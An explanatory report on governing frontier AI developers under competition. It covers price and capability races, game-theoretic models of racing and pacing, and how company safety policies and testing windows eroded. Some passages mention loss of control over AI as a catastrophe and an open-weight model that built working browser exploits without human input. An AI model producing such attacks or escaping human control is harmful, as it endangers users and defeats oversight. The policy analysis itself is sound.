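# Governing frontier AI development under competition: whether it is feasible, and which rules could make developers faster

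## Frontier developers, their competition, and what governing them means

Frontier developers are companies that build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Governing them means placing rules or checks on how they develop those systems. These may come from the company itself, its industry, a state, or an agreement between states. Most proposals ask a developer to spend time or staff on something other than making its models more capable, such as longer testing before a release or access for outside inspectors. Because frontier developers compete with one another, a company that does this while its rivals do not may lose customers and standing to them. Much of the debate about frontier AI governance concerns how serious this conflict between governance and competition is, and whether well-designed rules can reduce it.

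### The competitors and what they compete for

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build models close to the frontier. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

The American companies keep their best models closed, so customers send requests to the company's servers and never get a copy of the model. Most Chinese developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and alter it. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, describes this as a Chinese strategy in which low prices and open access bring wide adoption, which in turn brings improvements that attract more users. There are exceptions, such as Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released in November 2026 without publishing the weights.

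Competition for customers is easiest to see in prices. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short unit of text), 20% less than its predecessor's $10 and $50. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a compilation of vendors' announcements. This was also a 20% cut for OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

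The companies also compete for capital, because training and running frontier models takes very large amounts of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). In *AI #192*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing and arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips. A developer would presumably find it harder to raise such sums if investors believed it was falling behind.

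Skilled researchers are also scarce, and governments partly control access to them. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points to the US Labor Department's decision in October 2026 to suspend green-card filings by Microsoft and other firms, which affects whom American companies can hire. The article also notes that none of the leading American companies has defined what "winning" would mean. High test scores do not guarantee revenue, and a cheap model that businesses use every day may never top a ranking.

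The American and Chinese governments have their own military and economic reasons to want their developers ahead. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful for both attack and defence. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away. On the economic side, Luong argues that China's open models reinforce its position in industry generally.

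The US government also restricts sales of advanced chips to China. DW reports that Chinese firms have responded by concentrating on open models that run on "good enough" technology. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%.

### How close the race is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 held the top position for about a year, and no model since has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about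 seven weeks. The lead has changed at least twice more since then, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and with Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November.

The seven-week figure is based on a count of models, though, and some of them replaced a model from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 took over from o1-mini. Rivals therefore overtake each other somewhat less often than the figure suggests.

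The gaps in score are also small. In late October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic 169 points each and Google's best 166. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points amount to roughly eleven weeks of progress. Fable 5.2 then beat the old record by five points, or about four months of progress, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts those two models at the top of the index. The order also depends on the subject. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic ahead in programming.

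The gap between the United States and China is larger, but it is still a matter of months. In Epoch AI's comparison, which covers models up to the end of 2025, every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios ran an article headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

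The evidence supported a narrower claim than the headline. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see on the screen. In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already replaced as its flagship in June. Three months later, Mantell and Stewart still placed the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models on cybersecurity. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated the lag of Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

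Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four months, or eight points, in general ability in the first part of 2026. At the usual rate of progress, eight points would be nearly seven months, which suggests how rough such conversions are. Still, the estimates consistently show that open-weight models remain months behind.

These figures matter for governance because they indicate how long a leader could slow down by itself before a rival passed it. A single American company probably has weeks, or a few months at best. The United States as a whole may have around half a year, if Chinese progress continues at the same rate.

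### What governance covers

Governance can operate at several levels, which differ mainly in how many competitors one rule binds. A company policy binds only the company that adopts it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit independent evaluators with "employee-like access". An industry standard binds the companies that join it, such as the six technology companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, the same month. National law binds every developer within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not the developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act, which has the force of law in each member state, puts duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

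An international agreement could bind rivals in different countries at once. International governance of frontier development still consists largely of proposals, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for international coordination on the rate of progress.

A rule that covers more competitors puts each of them at less of a disadvantage, because more of their rivals must follow it too. It is also usually harder to obtain. A company can adopt or drop a policy in a week, while an agreement between rival states may take years and requires a way for each to check on the other.

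At any of these levels, a rule may cover how AI is used or how it is developed. A rule on use might say whether a bank may let a model decide who gets a loan. It applies to the bank in the country where its customers live, whichever company built the model, and the bank cannot avoid it by building its software abroad. Rules on development cover how a company trains, tests, secures and releases its models, often before any customer has seen them. A developer under strict rules of this kind may face competitors in other countries who sell to the same customers without being bound by them. Competitive pressure is therefore a much greater problem for rules on development, which are the subject of what follows.

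Rules on use are not enough, as an experiment at Epoch AI illustrates. When the makers of a web browser publish a security fix, it takes time to reach users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues report that when Epoch's researchers gave this task to GLM-5.3, working offline, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, without human input, for about $1,000 each. Anyone prepared to do this to real users is already willing to break the law. The developer made the tool available to them earlier, when it trained a model with that skill and published its weights.

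Release comes between development and use, and it belongs with development because the developer makes the decision. Some companies already restrict release. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that have passed its verification programmes.

### Three meanings of speed

Discussions of whether governance "slows AI down" often run together three quantities that can move in different directions.

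Working speed is how much progress a developer makes in a week when nothing stops it. It depends on the developer's staff, compute and overhead, which is the share of its working capacity that goes to complying with safety rules and checks. Effective speed is the developer's average progress over a longer time, counting the time it loses to checks, failures, stoppages and rework. A stoppage is a period in which the developer halts training, testing or release after a failure or a warning. The pace of the frontier is how fast the best capability available anywhere rises.

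Epoch's figure of 14 points a year is one estimate of the frontier's pace. OpenAI has suggested another way to track it, as thezvi, in *AI #197*, reported in December 2026: the company published a record of how well its successive base models predict text. (A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.)

A rule can lower one of these speeds while raising another. Suppose a developer makes ten units of progress in each month of uninterrupted work but loses three months of the year to a security failure and the repairs after it. It ends the year with 90 units. Now suppose new checks use a tenth of its capacity, cutting its progress to nine units a month, but catch most problems early enough that it loses only one month. It ends the year with 99 units, so its effective speed has risen by 10% even though its working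 speed has fallen by 10%. These numbers are invented, and the result could as easily go the other way. If the checks prevented nothing, the developer would end the year with 81 units.

A leading company that slows down alone reduces its own effective speed, but it hardly changes the pace of the frontier if a rival is only weeks behind. A common rule, one limit that binds every competitor at once, could slow the frontier while leaving the companies in roughly the same order. A set of checks that raised every developer's effective speed would probably make the frontier advance faster. The companies would welcome that, but people who think AI is already advancing faster than society can manage would not.

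### The two questions

The first question is whether anyone can establish and maintain governance of frontier development when each competitor stands to gain by moving faster than the others. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance across all frontier developers.

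The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so people at rival companies described the same pressure. Their shared account is good evidence of how that pressure feels to insiders, but weaker evidence that no company could realistically slow down, particularly as established companies may have commercial reasons to prefer a limit that binds everyone. According to International Business Times, critics have already called the chief executives' informal agreement on pacing "a cartel".

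The second question is whether some kinds of governance could increase developers' effective speed. If a rule does, a company has a reason to adopt it on its own, and its rivals have a reason to copy it. If a rule only slows developers down, someone has to bind all the competitors to it and check that they comply. The answer is likely to vary from rule to rule. A check that finds a security hole before the hole halts a training run may save the developer more time than it takes. A cap on the research share, the fraction of compute that a developer spends on making its models more capable, mostly would not, because it is meant to slow that work.

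## Why competition rewards speed over safety

The usual explanation for hasty AI development is that precautions take time, so developers who take them lose to those who don't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and work on AI competition still builds on it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first, so precautions lower a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

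A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. The cut also reduces its payoff, but only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Each team therefore keeps cutting safety until the expected gain per unit cut, se/μ, equals the expected loss, 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

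When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so skipping precautions is less likely to cause a disaster, but the team gains as much as before by skipping them. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

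The model predicts the direction of competition's effect on safety, but not its size. Its teams also choose only once, so no team can slow down and see whether the others follow.

### The price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size of the effect. The paper considers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to devote to research and keeps that share constant throughout the period. A fixed 5% of compute goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

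A higher research share shortens the period only modestly. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to about 22. The effect is small because compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each stage.

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophes, such as a loss of control over AI. It rises with model capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe at one developer eliminates the future profits of all of them. Delay gives safety researchers more time but also adds months of exposure to dangerous systems. In Gan's baseline, the extra research time has the larger effect, so delay reduces the danger.

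Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when the industry takes one month longer.

If one of N equally matched developers takes an extra month by itself, its delay removes only V/N, because its own systems produce only one Nth of the industry's hazard. It has to weigh this benefit against two drawbacks.

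The first cost of waiting a month is that the developer's profits arrive a month later. Gan writes r for the monthly discount rate, the fraction by which this delay reduces the value of those profits.

A developer that delays also falls behind in the contest for commercial leadership. Each of the N developers keeps an ordinary business worth B if there is no catastrophe, but only one wins a prize worth Π. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning. With κ at 0.075, a one-month lead raises its odds against a rival by about 8%, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. The prize's share of everything at stake is π = Π/(Π + NB). For equally matched developers, a month's delay reduces the expected payoff by a fraction κ(N−1)π/N.

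The developer accepts the month if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs together:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's result:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, the smallest cut in hazard for which a developer will wait another month.

In the baseline, there are three developers, the discount rate r is 0.25% a month, and the prize is worth three times the ordinary business, B, so π is one half. If a developer falls a month behind, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%. It therefore loses 0.05B of an expected stake of 2B, or 2.5%, and discounting raises the total loss to 2.75%. Since one developer's delay removes only a third of V, V has to be three times that loss, or about 8.3% a month, to offset it.

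Gan attributes 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3% to discounting, 0.50 to the hazard externality (the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others), and the remaining 7.5 to the contest.

If a common rule makes all three developers wait together, none of them loses ground, and the industry gets the full cut in hazard. The only remaining loss is from discounting, so waiting a month is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%. A racing developer would wait only if V were at least 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. In a scenario with a 75% probability of catastrophe, a cut of that size would lower the probability by about two percentage points.

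### What the hurdles imply

The table gives Gan's results for several arrangements. In the second row, the developers still choose separately, but the prize goes to one of them by lottery, so moving faster does not help a developer win it.

| Arrangement | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
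| Three developers, prize by lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The common rule in the table maximises the developers' combined payoff. That payoff excludes what customers would gain from better AI and what the rest of the world would lose in a catastrophe. Even companies that cared only about their profits would prefer this rule to racing if each could be sure the others would follow it.

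A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, which no government or company is likely to accept for nearly six years. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the end of the period by at most 12 months. That rule allows a research share of 7.7% and results in a 47% probability of catastrophe. A year of shared delay would therefore remove much of the danger, but far less than the full rule would.

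Unilateral restraint achieves much less than the common rule. When one of the three developers adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about 27% of what the common rule achieves. Milder restraint does only slightly better in proportion. If one developer limits itself to a 10% share, the probability falls to 68%, which is about 30% of the way to the 52% that the same limit on everyone would achieve.

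The restrained developer would also have a continuing incentive to speed up again, because at the slow pace another month of delay is worth much less than 8.3%. Gan concludes that developers would not keep a voluntary pledge to adopt the common share.

### How much depends on the inputs

Several of the numbers in this scenario are inputs. Gan takes the 18-month period and the 75% probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing developers put half their compute into research. He then sets κ at whatever value makes that choice rational. The calculation therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward a head start if developers raced at this speed, and what would follow from changing the rules, but it cannot show that they will race at this speed.

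How much the contest explains depends most on the 75% figure. Gan repeats the exercise with 25% instead, again setting κ so that developers choose a 50% share. The racing hurdle is then only 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Making the prize a lottery closes 69% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the baseline.

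Even those percentages overstate the contest's role, because they depend on which cause Gan removes first. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. If Gan first makes each developer count all of its own hazard, the contest explains only 39% of the gap in the baseline and 20% in the milder case. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65% in the baseline and 44% in the milder case. The contest is therefore the main cause of racing if AI is extremely dangerous, and one of two comparable causes if the danger is more moderate.

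In the calculation, below a probability of about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past a 50% research share, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the period and does not let developers change their research share as they watch one another. Safety effort is fixed in the main results. When Gan raises it, the developers race faster, which offsets part of the gain.

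### More competitors, and whether they follow a cautious one

Gan's hurdle rises with the number of developers because each one is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals from whom it might take the prize. This comparison assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's total hazard stays the same however many developers there are. If each additional developer instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, research shares can fall as the field grows. Total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

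Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) In Gan's model a new developer brings its own compute, whereas in theirs the firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. When more firms divide the pool, more of it goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

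They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive who warns about AI while investing billions in it may be sincere.

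Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend enough of the extra resources on precautions, but more dangerous if there are more. Restricting compute could therefore make AGI less safe when there are only a few developers.

The two models differ on whether one developer's caution spreads to others. According to the University of Chicago article, a firm that can convincingly commit itself to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. When one developer holds back, its rivals' chances improve, and they may either ease off or push harder. If there are N equal developers and one holds back slightly, the others ease off only if the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times a developer's ordinary business. That means more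 than three times with three developers and more than 15 times with five. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly at this threshold, so a little restraint by one developer has no effect on the others, and a great deal of it has the partial effect described above.

Nobody has measured how large the prize is relative to a frontier developer's ordinary business. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume either that rivals will follow a cautious leader or that they will always speed up to take its place.

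Competition can even slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release a risky AI system. A first-mover advantage can lead them to release too early, especially if their systems are similar. But a firm may also wait so that its rivals find the problems at their own expense. This incentive to wait probably applies more to releasing a product than to training the next model, where a developer that waits may not learn what its rivals discovered.

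### When racing is not inevitable

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that earn profits continuously, rather than competing for one large reward as in the models discussed so far. Each firm earns more when its own systems improve and less when its rival's improve. At every moment, each firm can choose any speed from zero to a maximum of one, and it can see what the other has done.

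Fudenberg and Koh model safety as a threshold that rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' maximum speed. The threshold represents the progress of safety research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They call it racing when both firms always go at full speed, and pacing when both advance together along the threshold.

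Which of these can last depends on how the danger compares with the profit that a firm gives up by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms pace, each gives up growth in profit of (1−g)(α−β). If the firm in front slows down alone, it gives up (1−g)α, which is more, because its rival's progress keeps eating into its profits. These two amounts divide the possibilities into three ranges:

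- If the hazard from racing is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either of them would do better by racing whatever the other did.
- If the hazard lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves.
- If the hazard is above (1−g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot. Even a leader whose rival never slows down would gain by holding back for a while.

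In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Two level firms do better if both pace, with a payoff of 0.40 per unit of current profit each, than if both race, which gives each about 0.345. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then has to race again once the rival catches up, gets slightly less than 0.340. A leader that expects its rival to race therefore does better to race too, although trying restraint would reduce its payoff by only about 1.5%.

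In the middle range, governance might only need to give each firm good reason to believe that the other will slow down. In the lowest range, it would also need to enforce any agreement, because firms would otherwise abandon it. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster and when firms are more patient.

No one knows which range describes the present competition. The firms in the model also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so a danger that the public would find intolerable could still be too small to make them slow down.

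Other work suggests that greater danger may not restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", conditions in which competitors deploy advanced AI even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the catastrophe becomes more likely. Fudenberg and Koh get the opposite result partly because the danger in their model depends on the most capable firm, so a leader that slows down becomes safer for a time. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that steps back remains exposed to what the others do. A real frontier developer is somewhere between these cases. If its closest rival is only weeks behind, slowing down alone lowers the danger for a few weeks at most.

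Fudenberg and Koh then consider what happens when firms can hide their progress. A developer often uses a model internally for some time before releasing it, and rivals see only what it releases. If this lag is L, a firm that has promised to pace can race in secret for that long and build a lead of L × (1−g) before anyone notices. For example, if g is one half, a six-month lag would give it a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed. The rival may race in response, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead and the extra profit.

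In the middle range, pacing continues only if the lag is shorter than some critical length. This result also requires that the hazard never rises above the upper amount, however far ahead of safety the firms get. A firm could therefore benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. In the lowest range, openness makes no difference because the firms would race anyway.

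Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams and the values used earlier, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn everyone's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. The two results are compatible because teams that choose only once can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that choose again every month can also use it to check that the other is keeping its word. Competition between frontier developers looks more like the repeated case, so transparency will probably help if developers have agreed to some restraint. Without such an agreement, publishing how close the race is could still make it more dangerous.

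### People in an artificial race

These results all concern idealised decision-makers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

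The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that their general attitude to risk, measured separately, would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices.

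The researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponent. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, with the other factors at their baseline values. Participants who began with an Unsafe choice also tended to make more Unsafe choices later.

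The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers formed these hypotheses after their original ones had failed, so the new hypotheses need to be tested in another experiment before they deserve much weight.

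The setup also left out the hazard externality, because each participant's recklessness endangered only that participant. The pairs still raced, which fits the view that rivalry alone can produce risky behaviour. But participants in a short game lack the board, lawyers and months to decide that a company has. The finding about opponents' moves is most useful as a hint that one side's visible restraint might encourage restraint in the other, as it can in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

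### Is it really a race?

Some critics reject the premise of these models. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies. In their view, a lead in AI has some value, as in any industry, but it does not last.

Their main reason is that a leader's knowledge spreads to its competitors. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a comparable model four months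 later. Competitors can also train their models on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Arbel and Tokson add that customers switch easily between models, so the first company to arrive cannot lock them in. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. But those leads rest on factories and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

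The lack of a finish line somewhat weakens the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which the reward goes to whoever is first. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line either, so it is unaffected. Its firms race whenever the danger is low enough, because a more capable firm earns more than its rival for as long as it stays ahead.

Knowledge leaks are a more serious problem for the argument because they make a head start less valuable. Gan's model gives an idea of how much this could matter. When he halves the contest sensitivity, the three developers cut their research share from 50% to about 8%, the takeoff period lengthens to 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

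He also considers an extreme case in which every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. They then share a single frontier, so none of them can get ahead, and each developer's research adds to a danger that it bears in full. So they slow down to the same pace as under a common rule.

Real leaks are slower and less complete. DeepSeek took four months to answer o1, a long time in a market where the lead has typically changed hands about every seven weeks. In four months, a company can earn a great deal and work on its next model. Leaks also help followers keep up, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has to keep improving its models.

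Arbel and Tokson discuss one case in which a lead might last, where an AI system is good enough to improve itself and could widen its advantage with every step. They doubt that this would continue for long, since returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would set limits. Gan's takeoff period comes close to this case, because the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. A reader who shares Arbel and Tokson's doubts has reason to give less weight to Gan's figures, but not to the general mechanism.

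Developers also act on what they believe the prize is. If they overestimate it, they will still race for it until they learn otherwise. Arbel and Tokson accept something close to this when they warn that talk of a race may create one, and they agree that racing is bad for safety.

How much their objection weakens the case for a common rule depends on the danger. Even if a head start were worth nothing, Gan's developers would count only part of the hazard they create. This makes little difference in the 75% scenario, where removing the contest closes nine-tenths of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it closes 69% of the gap when the assumed probability is 25%, 35% at 15%, and none at about 12%.

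## Which commitments and laws have survived competition

In Gan's model, a developer that is alone in promising restraint soon has a reason to break the promise, and a rule that binds every developer removes much of that reason. The record since 2023 is a rough check on this. Frontier developers published safety policies, signed joint statements and came under new laws while competing, and several of these commitments changed or disappeared within a few years.

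The check is rough because competition is rarely the only possible explanation for a change. A company may have found that its own rules were badly designed, or an election may have brought in a government with other priorities. The most useful cases are those where whoever weakened a commitment cited competition as the reason.

### Company safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) based on how dangerous its abilities were in tests, and higher levels required stricter safeguards. If Anthropic could not meet its own requirements, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Other leading developers then adopted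 similar policies.

Before Anthropic backed away from its promise to pause, it backed away from a smaller one, which was to define level four by the time it reached level three. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections because the model might have been able to help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promised definition was still incomplete. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did contain thresholds for level four, but those thresholds lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. The exchange doesn't show that competition caused the change, but it does show how easily a company can revise a promise that nobody else can enforce.

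Competition played a clearer part in the loss of the pause pledge. Anthropic dropped it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other developers match them. If Anthropic alone kept them, it might fall behind, which it believes would itself be bad for safety. It therefore turned some of the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is Security Level 4, the second-highest level on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights from theft.

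This argument closely resembles Gan's result on unilateral restraint. It also suits a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, so it cannot settle whether Anthropic had to make the change.

GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The company gave up a limit on its future conduct and instead promised regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a detailed list of nonbinding safety goals. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These measures make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing, but they don't require it to stop.

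The change suggests that a company's promise to stop is unreliable if stopping would let a rival take its place. Some critics go further. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. This last view goes too far, since the existing safeguards stayed in place.

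OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for competition in their own policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

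Clauses like these tie a careful company's standards to the conduct of a less careful one. In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek released its V3.2 model with documentation that did not mention safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* judged that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, so it would not have met OpenAI's condition. A more capable model released the same way might well meet it. The article also warned that the omission strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners.

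A clause about rivals can also require stronger safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to match a competitor's safeguard if it is more effective than Anthropic's own and costs about the same. This could raise standards across the industry, but only for measures that cost little extra.

### Time for testing

A developer can also release a model sooner, without changing any written policy, by giving outside testers less time. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often have to share a single connection to the model, with a limited number of requests, so the time they get may not be enough for a thorough test.

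Developers give evaluators access to their models voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. He thinks this dependence explains both the short testing periods and the limited access.

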